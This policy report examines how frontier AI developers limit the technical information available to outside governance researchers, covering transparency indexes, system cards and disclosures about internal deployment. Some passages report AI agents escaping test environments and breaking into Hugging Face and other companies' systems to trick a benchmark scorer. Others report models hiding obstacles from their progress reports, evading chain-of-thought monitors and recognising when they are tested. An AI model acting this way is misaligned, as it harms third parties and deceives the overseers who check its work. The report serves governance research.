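# Access to technical information about frontier AI for governance researchers outside the companies

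## What technical information do governance researchers need, and who holds it?

AI governance is the work of making laws, standards and institutions for artificial intelligence. Much of the research behind it comes from universities and non-profit organisations, whose staff advise legislators, draft proposed rules and comment on what AI companies do. This report uses "governance researchers" to mean these people, who study how society should govern AI and work for neither an AI company nor a government. They focus mostly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on the developers that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

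Governance researchers need technical information about how a developer built, tested, used and secured a model, and developers hold nearly all of it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, but leave much of this unpublished. This is called information asymmetry, which means that one party knows things that bear on a decision another party has to make. Outsiders cannot get the information by repeating the work themselves, because training a state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020.

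### Three tasks and the facts they need

Suppose a legislature asks a researcher where a new law on powerful models should begin to apply. Some existing rules use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). To propose a threshold, the researcher needs the training compute of existing models, to see which ones the law would cover, and some evidence of what models at each level can do. The researcher would also want to know how much compute models use when answering, because letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers ("inference-time scaling") makes it more capable without changing its training compute. For this reason, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists inference-time scaling as a possible problem for compute thresholds. It would also help to know whether a small model learned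 from the outputs of a much larger one (distillation), since its own training compute would then understate the computation behind it.

To judge a company's safety claim, researchers need details of the tests behind it. These claims usually appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Suppose a card reports that the model gave little help with planning a cyberattack. This is stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability if the testers used a version with few safeguards, because the public version may refuse to give help it could provide. Researchers therefore need to know which version the testers ran, which prompts and tools they used, how they scored the answers, and what the raw answers were. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely settles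 these questions or shows whether anyone softened or withheld an unwelcome finding. They add that a conclusion can go out of date within days or weeks, because companies keep changing the model and the software around it. A safety claim is also partly about the company, so researchers need information that no test of the model can provide, such as who can switch off a safeguard and who would notice.

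Forecasting when a capability will arrive runs into the problem that the public sees the frontier late. Leading companies have systems in-house that are more capable than the ones they sell. Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside the company, often comes before public release and sometimes without it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list what would help an outsider here:

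- how internal models score on public tests of AI research and software engineering, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro
- what share of the company's internal computing goes to running those models
- whether they typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days

A shift of computing and staff towards internal use would be a sign that the company is automating its own research. The test scores are probably now the weakest of these signs, since Charnock and colleagues note that the best models may be close to the ceiling on both tests. Developers release some of this material. Anthropic, for instance, reported an average fourfold gain in staff productivity from a model called Mythos Preview, but a forecaster can do little with that figure without knowing how the company measured it.

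A few numbers would give researchers much of what they need to assess the threshold and the forecast. To assess the safety claim, they need documents, logs and probably conversations with staff, which are harder to publish in a table.

### Why a subscription does not help much

Model access is the ability to run, fine-tune or inspect a model. It is easily confused with access to technical information because both are called "access". A researcher who pays for a chatbot or an application programming interface (API, which lets a program send the model prompts automatically) has some model access. They can put thousands of questions to the model, count how often it refuses, and compare this month's version with last month's. But they can't learn from this how much compute went into training or what the company's own testers found, and price and response speed give only faint clues about the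 model's size.

Some developers release model weights, the learned numerical values that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone with enough hardware can then examine the model's internal workings, but they still will not learn what data it was trained on unless the developer publishes that separately.

For *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 papers on AI safety and interviewed twelve AI researchers. They sorted what such researchers use into five categories, which are the standard classification.

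- **Sampling** means sending a model prompts and collecting its outputs, sometimes along with the probability the model gave to each possible next word.
- **Fine-tuning** means training the model further, on examples or rewards of the researcher's choosing.
- **Inspecting** means looking at the model's internal numbers, both the weights and the intermediate values it computes while it handles a prompt.
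- **Modifying** means changing those numbers, for example setting one part of the model to zero to find out what that part was doing.
- **Additional information**, which Bucknall and Trager call "meta", covers training data, snapshots of the model from earlier in training, families of related models of different sizes, and facts about architecture (how the network's components fit together), parameter count and training procedure.

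For policy work, additional information about a model matters most, especially its size, data and training. Sampling comes next because it lets a researcher check a developer's claim against how the public model behaves. Fine-tuning matters when the question is whether safeguards survive someone determined to remove them. Inspecting and modifying models are tasks for specialists, and a governance researcher will mostly rely on what they report. This ordering is a judgement based on the three tasks above. Bucknall and Trager's study cannot supply one because its interviewees were people who run experiments on models. Eight of the twelve raised missing model information as a problem, but they were not asked what someone drafting a statute would put first.

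The scheme was meant to help design structured access, a form of controlled access that lets an outsider do specified work without receiving the weights or other sensitive material. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) calls such taxonomies provisional, since new kinds of model may allow new kinds of access.

### What the five categories leave out

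Bucknall and Trager's scheme treats a model as something to study in isolation. Much of what policy has to deal with happens around the model or after it leaves the company, so governance researchers need at least four more kinds of information.

The first type of information is usage data, which shows who uses a model, for what, and with what results. Laboratory tests are a poor substitute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong test scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses. Several companies have begun to release usage data, though large gaps remain.

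Researchers also need information about incidents. When something goes wrong in testing or in use, the company may have an internal report, an email thread about whether to escalate, and complaints from users. Brundage and colleagues include all of these in a list of sources that an auditor might ask to see. Without a flow of incident reports, outsiders have trouble telling whether a company's precautions reduce harm. The list also includes compute accounting records, which an auditor could use to check how much training compute a developer declares. This matters for any law with a compute threshold, because the threshold works only if developers report their compute accurately.

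Governance researchers need to know how companies use their models internally, as well as what the models can do. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose which tasks their models perform in-house, which uses the company forbids, how many employees have access, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. They define an internally deployed model by the job it does, such as AI research or generating training data, so the term includes models that the public can also use. A subscriber may therefore be using the same model that is writing code for its successor and have no way to find out.

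The last kind of information is security practice, or how a developer protects weights and user data against theft or tampering. A promise to restrict a dangerous model to approved customers does little good if somebody can steal the model. Outsiders will always have trouble getting this information, because a detailed account of the defences would also help a thief.

### Who sees what

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts observers by how much of an AI system they can see. Observers with a white-box view see the model's internals and the training process. Those with a grey-box view have partial access, for instance to documentation and testing under controlled conditions. Those with a black-box view see only the system's inputs and outputs. Combining these three levels with what other sources report about practice gives a rough order,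 from the widest view to the narrowest.

Employees have access to the most technical information, though not all of them can see everything. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) starts from the professional norm that a company's internal auditors should have unrestricted access to records, systems and staff, but notes that giving more people access to model weights is itself a security risk.

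In principle, **embedded evaluators** come next, but the arrangement is so new that this placement is a guess. An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety claims, and an embedded one has staff working inside the developer with access to internal systems. Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, in September 2026. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the company was still working out what evaluators would be able to access.

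**Government testers**, mainly the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have had some privileged access to this information. Anthropic and OpenAI gave both bodies non-public versions of the classifiers that screen for misuse, so that their staff could try to break them. Some government testers have also seen internal documentation and chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

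**Contracted evaluators** vary in how much access they get. Brundage and colleagues found that most get the same black-box API as any customer, but a few get much more. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found new vulnerabilities. He may well have seen more of those systems than any government tester, so government testers rank above contracted evaluators only on average.

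**Paying users can** sample from a model, in bulk through the API, and can sometimes fine-tune it. **The public** has free chatbots, the press, and whatever developers choose to publish. Outside groups have begun to score developers on how much they publish.

Governance researchers are normally in the bottom two groups. They learn what the higher groups know only as far as those groups are allowed to share it, and passages can be removed from a report before publication (redaction), usually at the developer's request. The ranking also covers only what each group can see inside the company. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that nobody sees the whole system, and that outside researchers and ordinary users often notice behaviour that did not appear in controlled tests.

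### How publication narrowed, up to 2023

Developers used to publish much more about how they built their models. In the late 2010s, they normally presented a new language model in a research paper, and readers expected the paper to describe the model's design. When OpenAI presented GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it could describe the architecture largely by noting what had changed from its predecessor, GPT-2. The paper gave the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate for eight versions of the model, the largest with 175 billion parameters. It also gave the amount of training data (300 billion tokens, or word fragments), the share of the training mix that came from each dataset, and the type of chip. It disclosed a bug that had left some test material in the training data. Outsiders had all this information even though OpenAI did not release GPT-3's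 weights for download.

Two years later, readers could still compare rival companies' models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) has a table of parameters, training tokens and training compute for GPT-3 and for four model families from Google and DeepMind. The table gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for the largest of Google's PaLM models, about eight times as much. Readers could also check the compute figures, because the large models in the table used about six operations per parameter per token. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, that gives 3.15 × 10²³.

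OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) broke with this. It discloses that GPT-4 is a Transformer (the standard design for language models), that the training data came from public and licensed sources, and that OpenAI fine-tuned the model using human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", the report "contains no further details" about the model's size and architecture, the chips and compute used in training, how OpenAI built the dataset, or the training method. It does include many test results, from a simulated bar exam to wine-tasting theory, and a long system card. But its plot of performance against training compute sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much compute OpenAI used. OpenAI said it planned to give further details to "additional third parties" who could advise it on weighing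 competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

Everyone else had to guess how much text GPT-4 was trained on. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), a preprint from the same month, made an early attempt. It estimated that GPT-4 would have needed about 28 trillion tokens on one reading of OpenAI's scaling curves, but gave 2 trillion as a "more realistic" figure if the model had a different architecture, in which only part of the network works on each token. These estimates differ fourteenfold, and the token count is one of the two numbers from which anybody could have worked out the training compute in 2022.

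## How much do AI developers publish?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that by late 2025 only two of thirteen prominent AI companies, IBM and Writer, had disclosed how much compute the final training run of their flagship model used. Neither is a frontier developer. The index has scored companies on their openness since 2023, and this was its third round. It covers makers of "foundation models", general-purpose models that other products build on, so it includes some companies well behind the frontier.

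### How the index works

The team, from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, asks 100 questions, called indicators, about each company and its flagship model. Each indicator earns one point or none. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, such as data, labour, compute and money. Another 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. Notes for each indicator explain what counts as an answer. For example, the point for licensed data requires a company to name its five largest sources, which only IBM did.

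Companies can answer the questions themselves, and seven of the 23 that the team contacted in 2025 did so by writing reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. The team wrote reports on six more (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) from public sources, and used an AI agent to search for anything its members had missed. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined, so they have no score.

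Two team members scored every indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft and had a week to start responding. During this stage, companies corrected or expanded about 19 answers each on average, and the average score rose by nearly 10 points. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) puts the finished reports online in *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so readers can look up the answer behind any point a company earned.

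A company's score partly reflects the effort it put into reporting. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. One explanation is that companies put facts in their reports that outsiders could not have found. Another is that secretive companies don't volunteer to write reports. Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that outsiders can check, such as whether the model's weights are available to download. Companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 out of six, against 3.5 for the others, so secretiveness probably explains some of the gap.

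### Did companies become less open?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and just under 41 in December 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports the latest result.

IBM came top in 2025 with 95, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). After a gap of 20 points came Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39), OpenAI (35), DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26). Mistral had 18, and Midjourney and xAI were last with 14 each. Meta had scored 60 the year before, and Mistral 55. (The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit the published average.)

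The 17-point drop is a poor measure of how much less companies publish, because the team rewrote most of the test and scored a different set of companies. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine stayed the same. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Based on the published changes, the nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of only five or six points, so most of the 17-point drop comes from the change of companies. Among those nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven all lost points, about 14 each on average.

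The 2024 peak was unusual too. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, so a change of questions can't explain the rise from 37. But the team relied on public information in 2023, while in 2024 all 14 companies wrote reports. These reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company, so much of the improvement came from asking companies for information. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the team contacted in 2025 agreed to write a report, down from 74% in 2024. Mistral was one of the companies that stopped writing reports, and it had also replaced an open-weights flagship model with a closed one.

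Individual disclosures are safer to compare than totals. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOP) and training data size (1.2 trillion tokens), but in 2025 it disclosed neither. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 and then stopped doing so. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its 2025 flagship. Wan and colleagues also count Meta's hardware disclosure as a step back, because Meta first gave a chip count (16,000 A100s) and later gave only computing time (7.38 million hours on H100s). For estimating training compute, the later figure is arguably better, since a chip count is little use without the time the chips ran.

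Several companies stopped disclosing some kinds of information they had once published, but the scores can't be used to measure how far the industry as a whole has moved. The December 2025 edition seems to be the latest, with no sign of a 2026 edition by late November.

### What a point is worth

Wan and colleagues accept that companies earned points in earlier editions by publishing information that was no use to anyone, such as a statement that a language model is capable of "text generation". They responded by making the questions harder. To earn a point for describing capabilities, a company now has to list the ones it aimed for in post-training, the stage that refines a model after it has learned from its main body of data. For an evaluation to count as reproducible, the company has to publish the code and prompts.

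This deals with the emptiest answers, but a point can still mean less than it seems to. A company can earn one by saying that it does not have the information and naming the firm that does, such as a cloud provider that knows how much electricity a training run used. It can generally also earn one if a contract forbids disclosure and it says so clearly. AI21 Labs replaced an exact count of its chips (768 of one type and 2,048 of another) with "about 1,500 processors" of mixed types, and lost no points. Every indicator also has equal weight, so one about terms of use counts as much as one about training compute. The team scores what companies state, without checking it against their internal records.

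The top scores are also of limited use to governance researchers studying frontier models. IBM earned every available point on data and compute, but it put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million, a small fraction of what a frontier model costs. IBM's score of 95 is good evidence that a company can disclose nearly everything and still sell models, but it does not help anyone decide where to set a compute threshold for frontier models. For questions like that, the answers to individual indicators are more useful than the total score.

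### Which subjects are most opaque?

Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and how that use affects society. The table shows the share of available points that companies earned on nine subjects in 2025, based on figures from Wan and colleagues.

| Subject | What one of the indicators asks for | All 13 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
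|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data properties | The size of the training data | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Usage data | The amount of use | 25% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Compute | Compute used in the final training run | 26% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Impact | The five largest government contracts for the model | 29% | 29% | 29% | 14% |
| Data acquisition | The five largest sources of licensed data | 31% | 25% | 33% | 8% |
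| Risks | Results of risk tests done before release | 32% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | Evidence of how well they work | 37% | 80% | 40% | 80% |
| Capabilities | Overlap between training data and test questions | 40% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Acceptable use policy | How the company enforces it | 69% | 100% | 80% | 60% |

Anthropic does well on usage data because it published findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people use Claude for. But no company gave detailed figures for how much people use its flagship model, and ten of the thirteen published nothing about the energy, carbon or water used in training. Wan and colleagues compared their scores with outside estimates of compute and found that developers disclose the least about compute for the models that probably used the most.

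Twelve of the thirteen companies published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. No company disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out.

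Companies most often publish documents they need anyway. All thirteen companies publish terms of use, a log of model changes, and a list of permitted and prohibited uses.

### What a system card tells a policy reader

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose mostly the same information. Wan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, the two companies' flagship models in mid-2025, the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. Both companies published risk tests, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks, and reported how well their safeguards worked. Where the scores differed, Anthropic nearly always published more. OpenAI published more only about the terms of its bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws) and what happens to training data when a user asks for deletion.

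Google did worse on risk disclosure. It did not earn the point for publishing risk tests with Gemini 2.5, and it did not name its outside evaluators. Stanford HAI adds that Google released the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late, which drew scrutiny from British lawmakers because the company had publicly committed to releasing such documents.

OpenAI's system cards from late 2026 give much more space to safety tests than to training or internal deployment. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6, and the sections on internal deployment and safety tests both start on page 7. Tests of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends, take up more than 20 pages, and about 28 more cover how well a monitor can catch misbehaviour, partly by reading the model's chain of thought. These sections include outside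 tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and, on alignment, by Apollo Research.

A policy reader can learn a good deal from a system card, including findings that are unflattering to the company. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A researcher could cite any of these findings when advising a legislature.

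Other statements are harder to use. OpenAI says it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the new models. The phrase compares these safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones but doesn't establish whether they are strong enough. Test results were also hard to check in 2025, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk tests.

The largest omissions concern how the company built the model. For o3, OpenAI earned no points on compute, data properties or basic model information, which includes size and architecture. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, states in one sentence that GPT-5.2's training data came from the public internet, from partners, and from users, human trainers and researchers. That sentence gives no amounts, named sources or proportions, all of which OpenAI gave for GPT-3 in 2020.

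### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published its internal measurements of how well its successive models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Developers normally keep this kind of data private. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use this measure to compare models and to inform shared safety standards.

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To calculate log-perplexity, the developer takes a test text of N tokens, looks up the probability p that the model gave to each token that did come next, and averages the negative logarithms:

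log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measured how well its models predicted a fixed sample of company code that it had kept out of training. The score, where lower is better, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and recent models have reached about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

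OpenAI's perplexity scores give forecasters information that system cards do not. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi), Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although they came out almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and from teaching models to reason, and that pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

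The series has serious limits. Mint's *Explained* lists the main ones Pachocki concedes: reasoning step by step makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity, developers use different test data, and nobody knows how low the score can go. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief also objects that scores from different companies are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the chart may not correct for a change after GPT-4 in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens. If it doesn't, part of the movement in the score could come from the change of units. He also notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small.

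No other developer had published comparable figures when the Hindustan Times reported on the release. Outsiders can't work out from a perplexity score how much compute or data went into a model, because a better training method can lower the score too. OpenAI can also stop publishing the series at any time, just as it stopped naming its compute provider.

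## Which policy questions cannot be answered without the missing details?

Some questions that a legislature might reasonably ask about frontier AI are hard or impossible to answer from public information. These include how much of their own research developers have automated, how often models break out of the test environments meant to contain them, and which safeguards fail in everyday use, and for whom. An outside researcher who takes up one of these questions may have to drop the project or repeat a company's claim without checking it. They may also get a result they cannot explain, or drift towards a different question because public data exists for it.

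### Projects that never happen

Bucknall and Trager, who devised the five categories of access described earlier, also studied how limited access affects research. In April 2023 they collected safety papers that five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had published since 2020. They added papers that cited these, kept the 66 that met their criteria, and recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied.

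Company researchers mostly used models that their own organisation had built (26 of 37 papers), compared with only one of the 18 academic papers. Of the other academic papers, ten used models with public weights, five used an API, and two used a mixture. None of the 19 papers on alignment relied on an API. Bucknall and Trager think this may be because alignment research depends heavily on fine-tuning.

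These counts cover only existing papers, so they miss abandoned projects. The sample also started from the companies' own output, so it can't show how much of all safety research happens inside companies. The interviews are better evidence about abandoned projects. Seven of the twelve interviewees, all of whom worked mainly at universities, said that access to models could decide whether a project went ahead. One said their lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations". Another wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour but couldn't, because they had no practical way to fine-tune a suitable model. Models with public weights didn't help, because fine-tuning the largest ones was too expensive and complicated.

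Some of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to study abilities that only the largest models had. One gave the example of "variable binding", in which a user tells a model that x stands for one word and y for another, then carries on the conversation using x and y. GPT-4 could do this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so they were of little use for studying how a model does it. This obstacle has probably shrunk since 2023, because researchers now have more capable open models to experiment on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), for example, describes how the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, used an open-weight model to reconstruct a cyberattack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

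A lack of model access stopped these projects. A governance researcher is more likely to lack a fact, such as the training compute of the models that a proposed threshold would cover. Unlike an experimenter, they can still write the paper with a rough outside estimate in place of the real figure, or write about what companies ought to disclose. So in policy research, missing information may produce vague papers more often than abandoned ones, which would make the damage hard to count. This is a guess, since Bucknall and Trager did not interview people who do such work.

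### Results that nobody outside can explain

Eight interviewees complained about missing model information. They could not always tell which model an API was serving, how the developer had trained it, or what the API's fine-tuning service did to it. One of them studied how training with human feedback changes behaviour it was not meant to change. If a model did something worrying, this researcher could not tell whether it had learned the behaviour directly from the training data or generalised from something else.

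These two explanations call for different policies. If the behaviour came from the data, a rule requiring developers to document and clean their data might prevent it. If it arose because the model generalised, the same rule could fail to fix the problem while people believed the law had dealt with it.

Bucknall and Trager also found two published examples. In one, the author explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that its developer had fine-tuned it with human feedback. After publication, several credible sources told the author that the developer had not, which made the explanation irrelevant. Only people with inside knowledge could correct the error. In the other, a team was measuring the effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions. The team left out a comparison between OpenAI's InstructGPT and GPT-3 because it could not tell whether instruction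 tuning was the only difference between them.

Researchers also need the missing details to evaluate compute thresholds. Suppose two models took about the same training compute, but one is far better at finding software vulnerabilities. A researcher can establish this by testing both. But to judge whether the threshold is still a sensible point for a law to start applying, they need to know whether the difference comes from better data, distillation, or letting the model reason for longer. A legislature could account for longer reasoning by also counting inference compute, but that would not account for better data or distillation.

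Some research does not need the missing details. Several interviewees said there was still plenty of useful work in testing how models behave, which takes only prompts and outputs. A small disclosure can also help a lot. When OpenAI published a list that matched the models in its papers to the names in its API, one researcher called it "hugely helpful".

### How far have developers automated their own research?

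If a company's models can do much of the work of building their successors, capabilities may advance faster than lawmakers expect, and rules that apply only when a model goes on sale may take effect too late. Whether to regulate internal deployment therefore depends partly on how much research the models already do.

Most of what outsiders know about the automation of AI development comes from company statements. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug a training run. They also quote Anthropic as saying that staff widely used its Mythos model during the later stages of the model's development. Outsiders can tell from these statements that automation is happening, but not how much.

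Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's fourfold gain in staff productivity, mentioned earlier, how much faster its research now goes. Suppose the gain means that staff write code four times as fast. If coding used to take up half of an eight-hour day, those four hours become one, so the day's work takes five hours and research goes 1.6 times as fast. If coding took up 90% of the day, research would go about three times as fast. Neither figure is right if experiments spend most of their time waiting for chips.

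OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is difficult to use for a similar reason. OpenAI both wrote the threshold and judged that the model had reached it. It is also unclear whether a company would be tempted to overstate or understate such a claim, because fast progress towards automated research may impress investors but also invites regulation.

The disclosures that Charnock and colleagues propose fall into four categories. The right-hand column of the table gives a policy question that each category could help answer.

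| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose | Policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Whether internal models are variants of public ones, and where they are much more capable | Do rules that start at public release start too late? |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, and how long they run without human steering | How much AI research have companies automated? |
| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place, and whether testers tried to make a model fool it | Would the company notice if a model misbehaved? |
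| Governance | How staff report incidents, and what the company plans to do if it sees worrying behaviour | Who would act on a warning? |

Charnock and colleagues say that neither California's frontier AI law, SB 53, nor the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI specifies what companies should disclose about internal deployments. They suggest that companies publish benchmark scores for internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Regular reports would help forecasters more than occasional announcements, because a company that chooses when to report can wait until its scores look good.

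The answers would still come from the company, though some could be roughly cross-checked. If a developer reported little automation but gave most of its internal computing to models doing AI research, people would have reason to ask questions. But the scheme would mostly replace vague claims with precise ones, and checking them would still take somebody with access to the records. Charnock and colleagues point out that a disclosure creates a record, which people can later compare with what the company says and does. Precise claims would help with this, because aphrase like "widely used internally" is too vague to hold a company to.

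### Could outsiders have discovered the Hugging Face intrusion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also broken into other organisations' systems. In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting these events, but says that outside the labs "there was no way to discover, reproduce, or verify what had happened".

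The Hugging Face case doesn't fit this claim very well. Hugging Face detected the intrusion without help from OpenAI, using monitoring software that uses language models to separate real warnings from noise, and disclosed it on 16 July. It could tell from its logs that a swarm of AI agents had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model the agents ran on, or whether that model was a hosted commercial model or an open-weight one.

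OpenAI did not know at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected its own data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company found evidence that its agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July. Taylor (2026), who set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing.

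An outsider discovered the attack but not its source. Hugging Face had called in forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, and they might have traced it eventually, but OpenAI provided the link to its source.

Holz's claim about reproducing what happened is better supported. The agents ran on two models, and the one that led the effort was a research prototype that OpenAI uses only internally. Both models lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, and some runs were allowed far more reasoning than any customer can buy. Forlini adds that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt that researchers gave the agents. Anyone can run the public version of the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same benchmark, but the conditions would be so different that a clean result would mean little.

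Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's account against the technical account that Hugging Face published on 29 July, which includes code and evidence from its own systems. But a victim's logs record only an intruder's actions, so they can't establish its motive. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read transcripts from OpenAI and found that the agents could already produce the benchmark's answers and had mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. News reports commonly described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the benchmark. The difference matters to someone writing rules for AI testing, because locking away the answers would not have removed the motive.

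Anthropic's incidents support Holz much better. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Two of the organisations did not know until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the following day. It had evidently held the records for up to three months before OpenAI's disclosure prompted anyone to check them for break-ins.

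Outside detection therefore depends on there being a victim with good monitoring, as Hugging Face had. If a model quietly sabotaged a safety experiment inside the company that built it, nothing would show up on anyone else's servers. A duty to report incidents would not have made OpenAI disclose this one before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know about it. Estimating how often models escape from tests therefore requires someone to look for escapes first.

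Anthropic's review gives a crude rate of three incidents in 141,006 sessions, or about one in 47,000. This is a poor guide to the risk, because a break-in was very unlikely in any session where the model had no route to the internet. A useful rate would count only sessions with such a route, and would also cover other developers, whose containment may be better or worse.

### Studying whatever is public

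A researcher who can't get data on one subject can usually switch to another where data is available. This does no harm in any single case, but if enough researchers do it, whole areas of policy go unstudied.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for such areas in 9,439 papers on generative AI. Researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities published these papers between January 2020 and March 2025. The team used a language model to help class 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies.

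They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-stakes uses and risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. When a paper had authors from several institutions, each institution got credit for its share. Of the companies' 1,527 papers, 67 (4%) dealt with these subjects, compared with 217 (6%) of the universities' 3,578. Both percentages are of all generative AI papers, rather than of the 1,178 safety papers.

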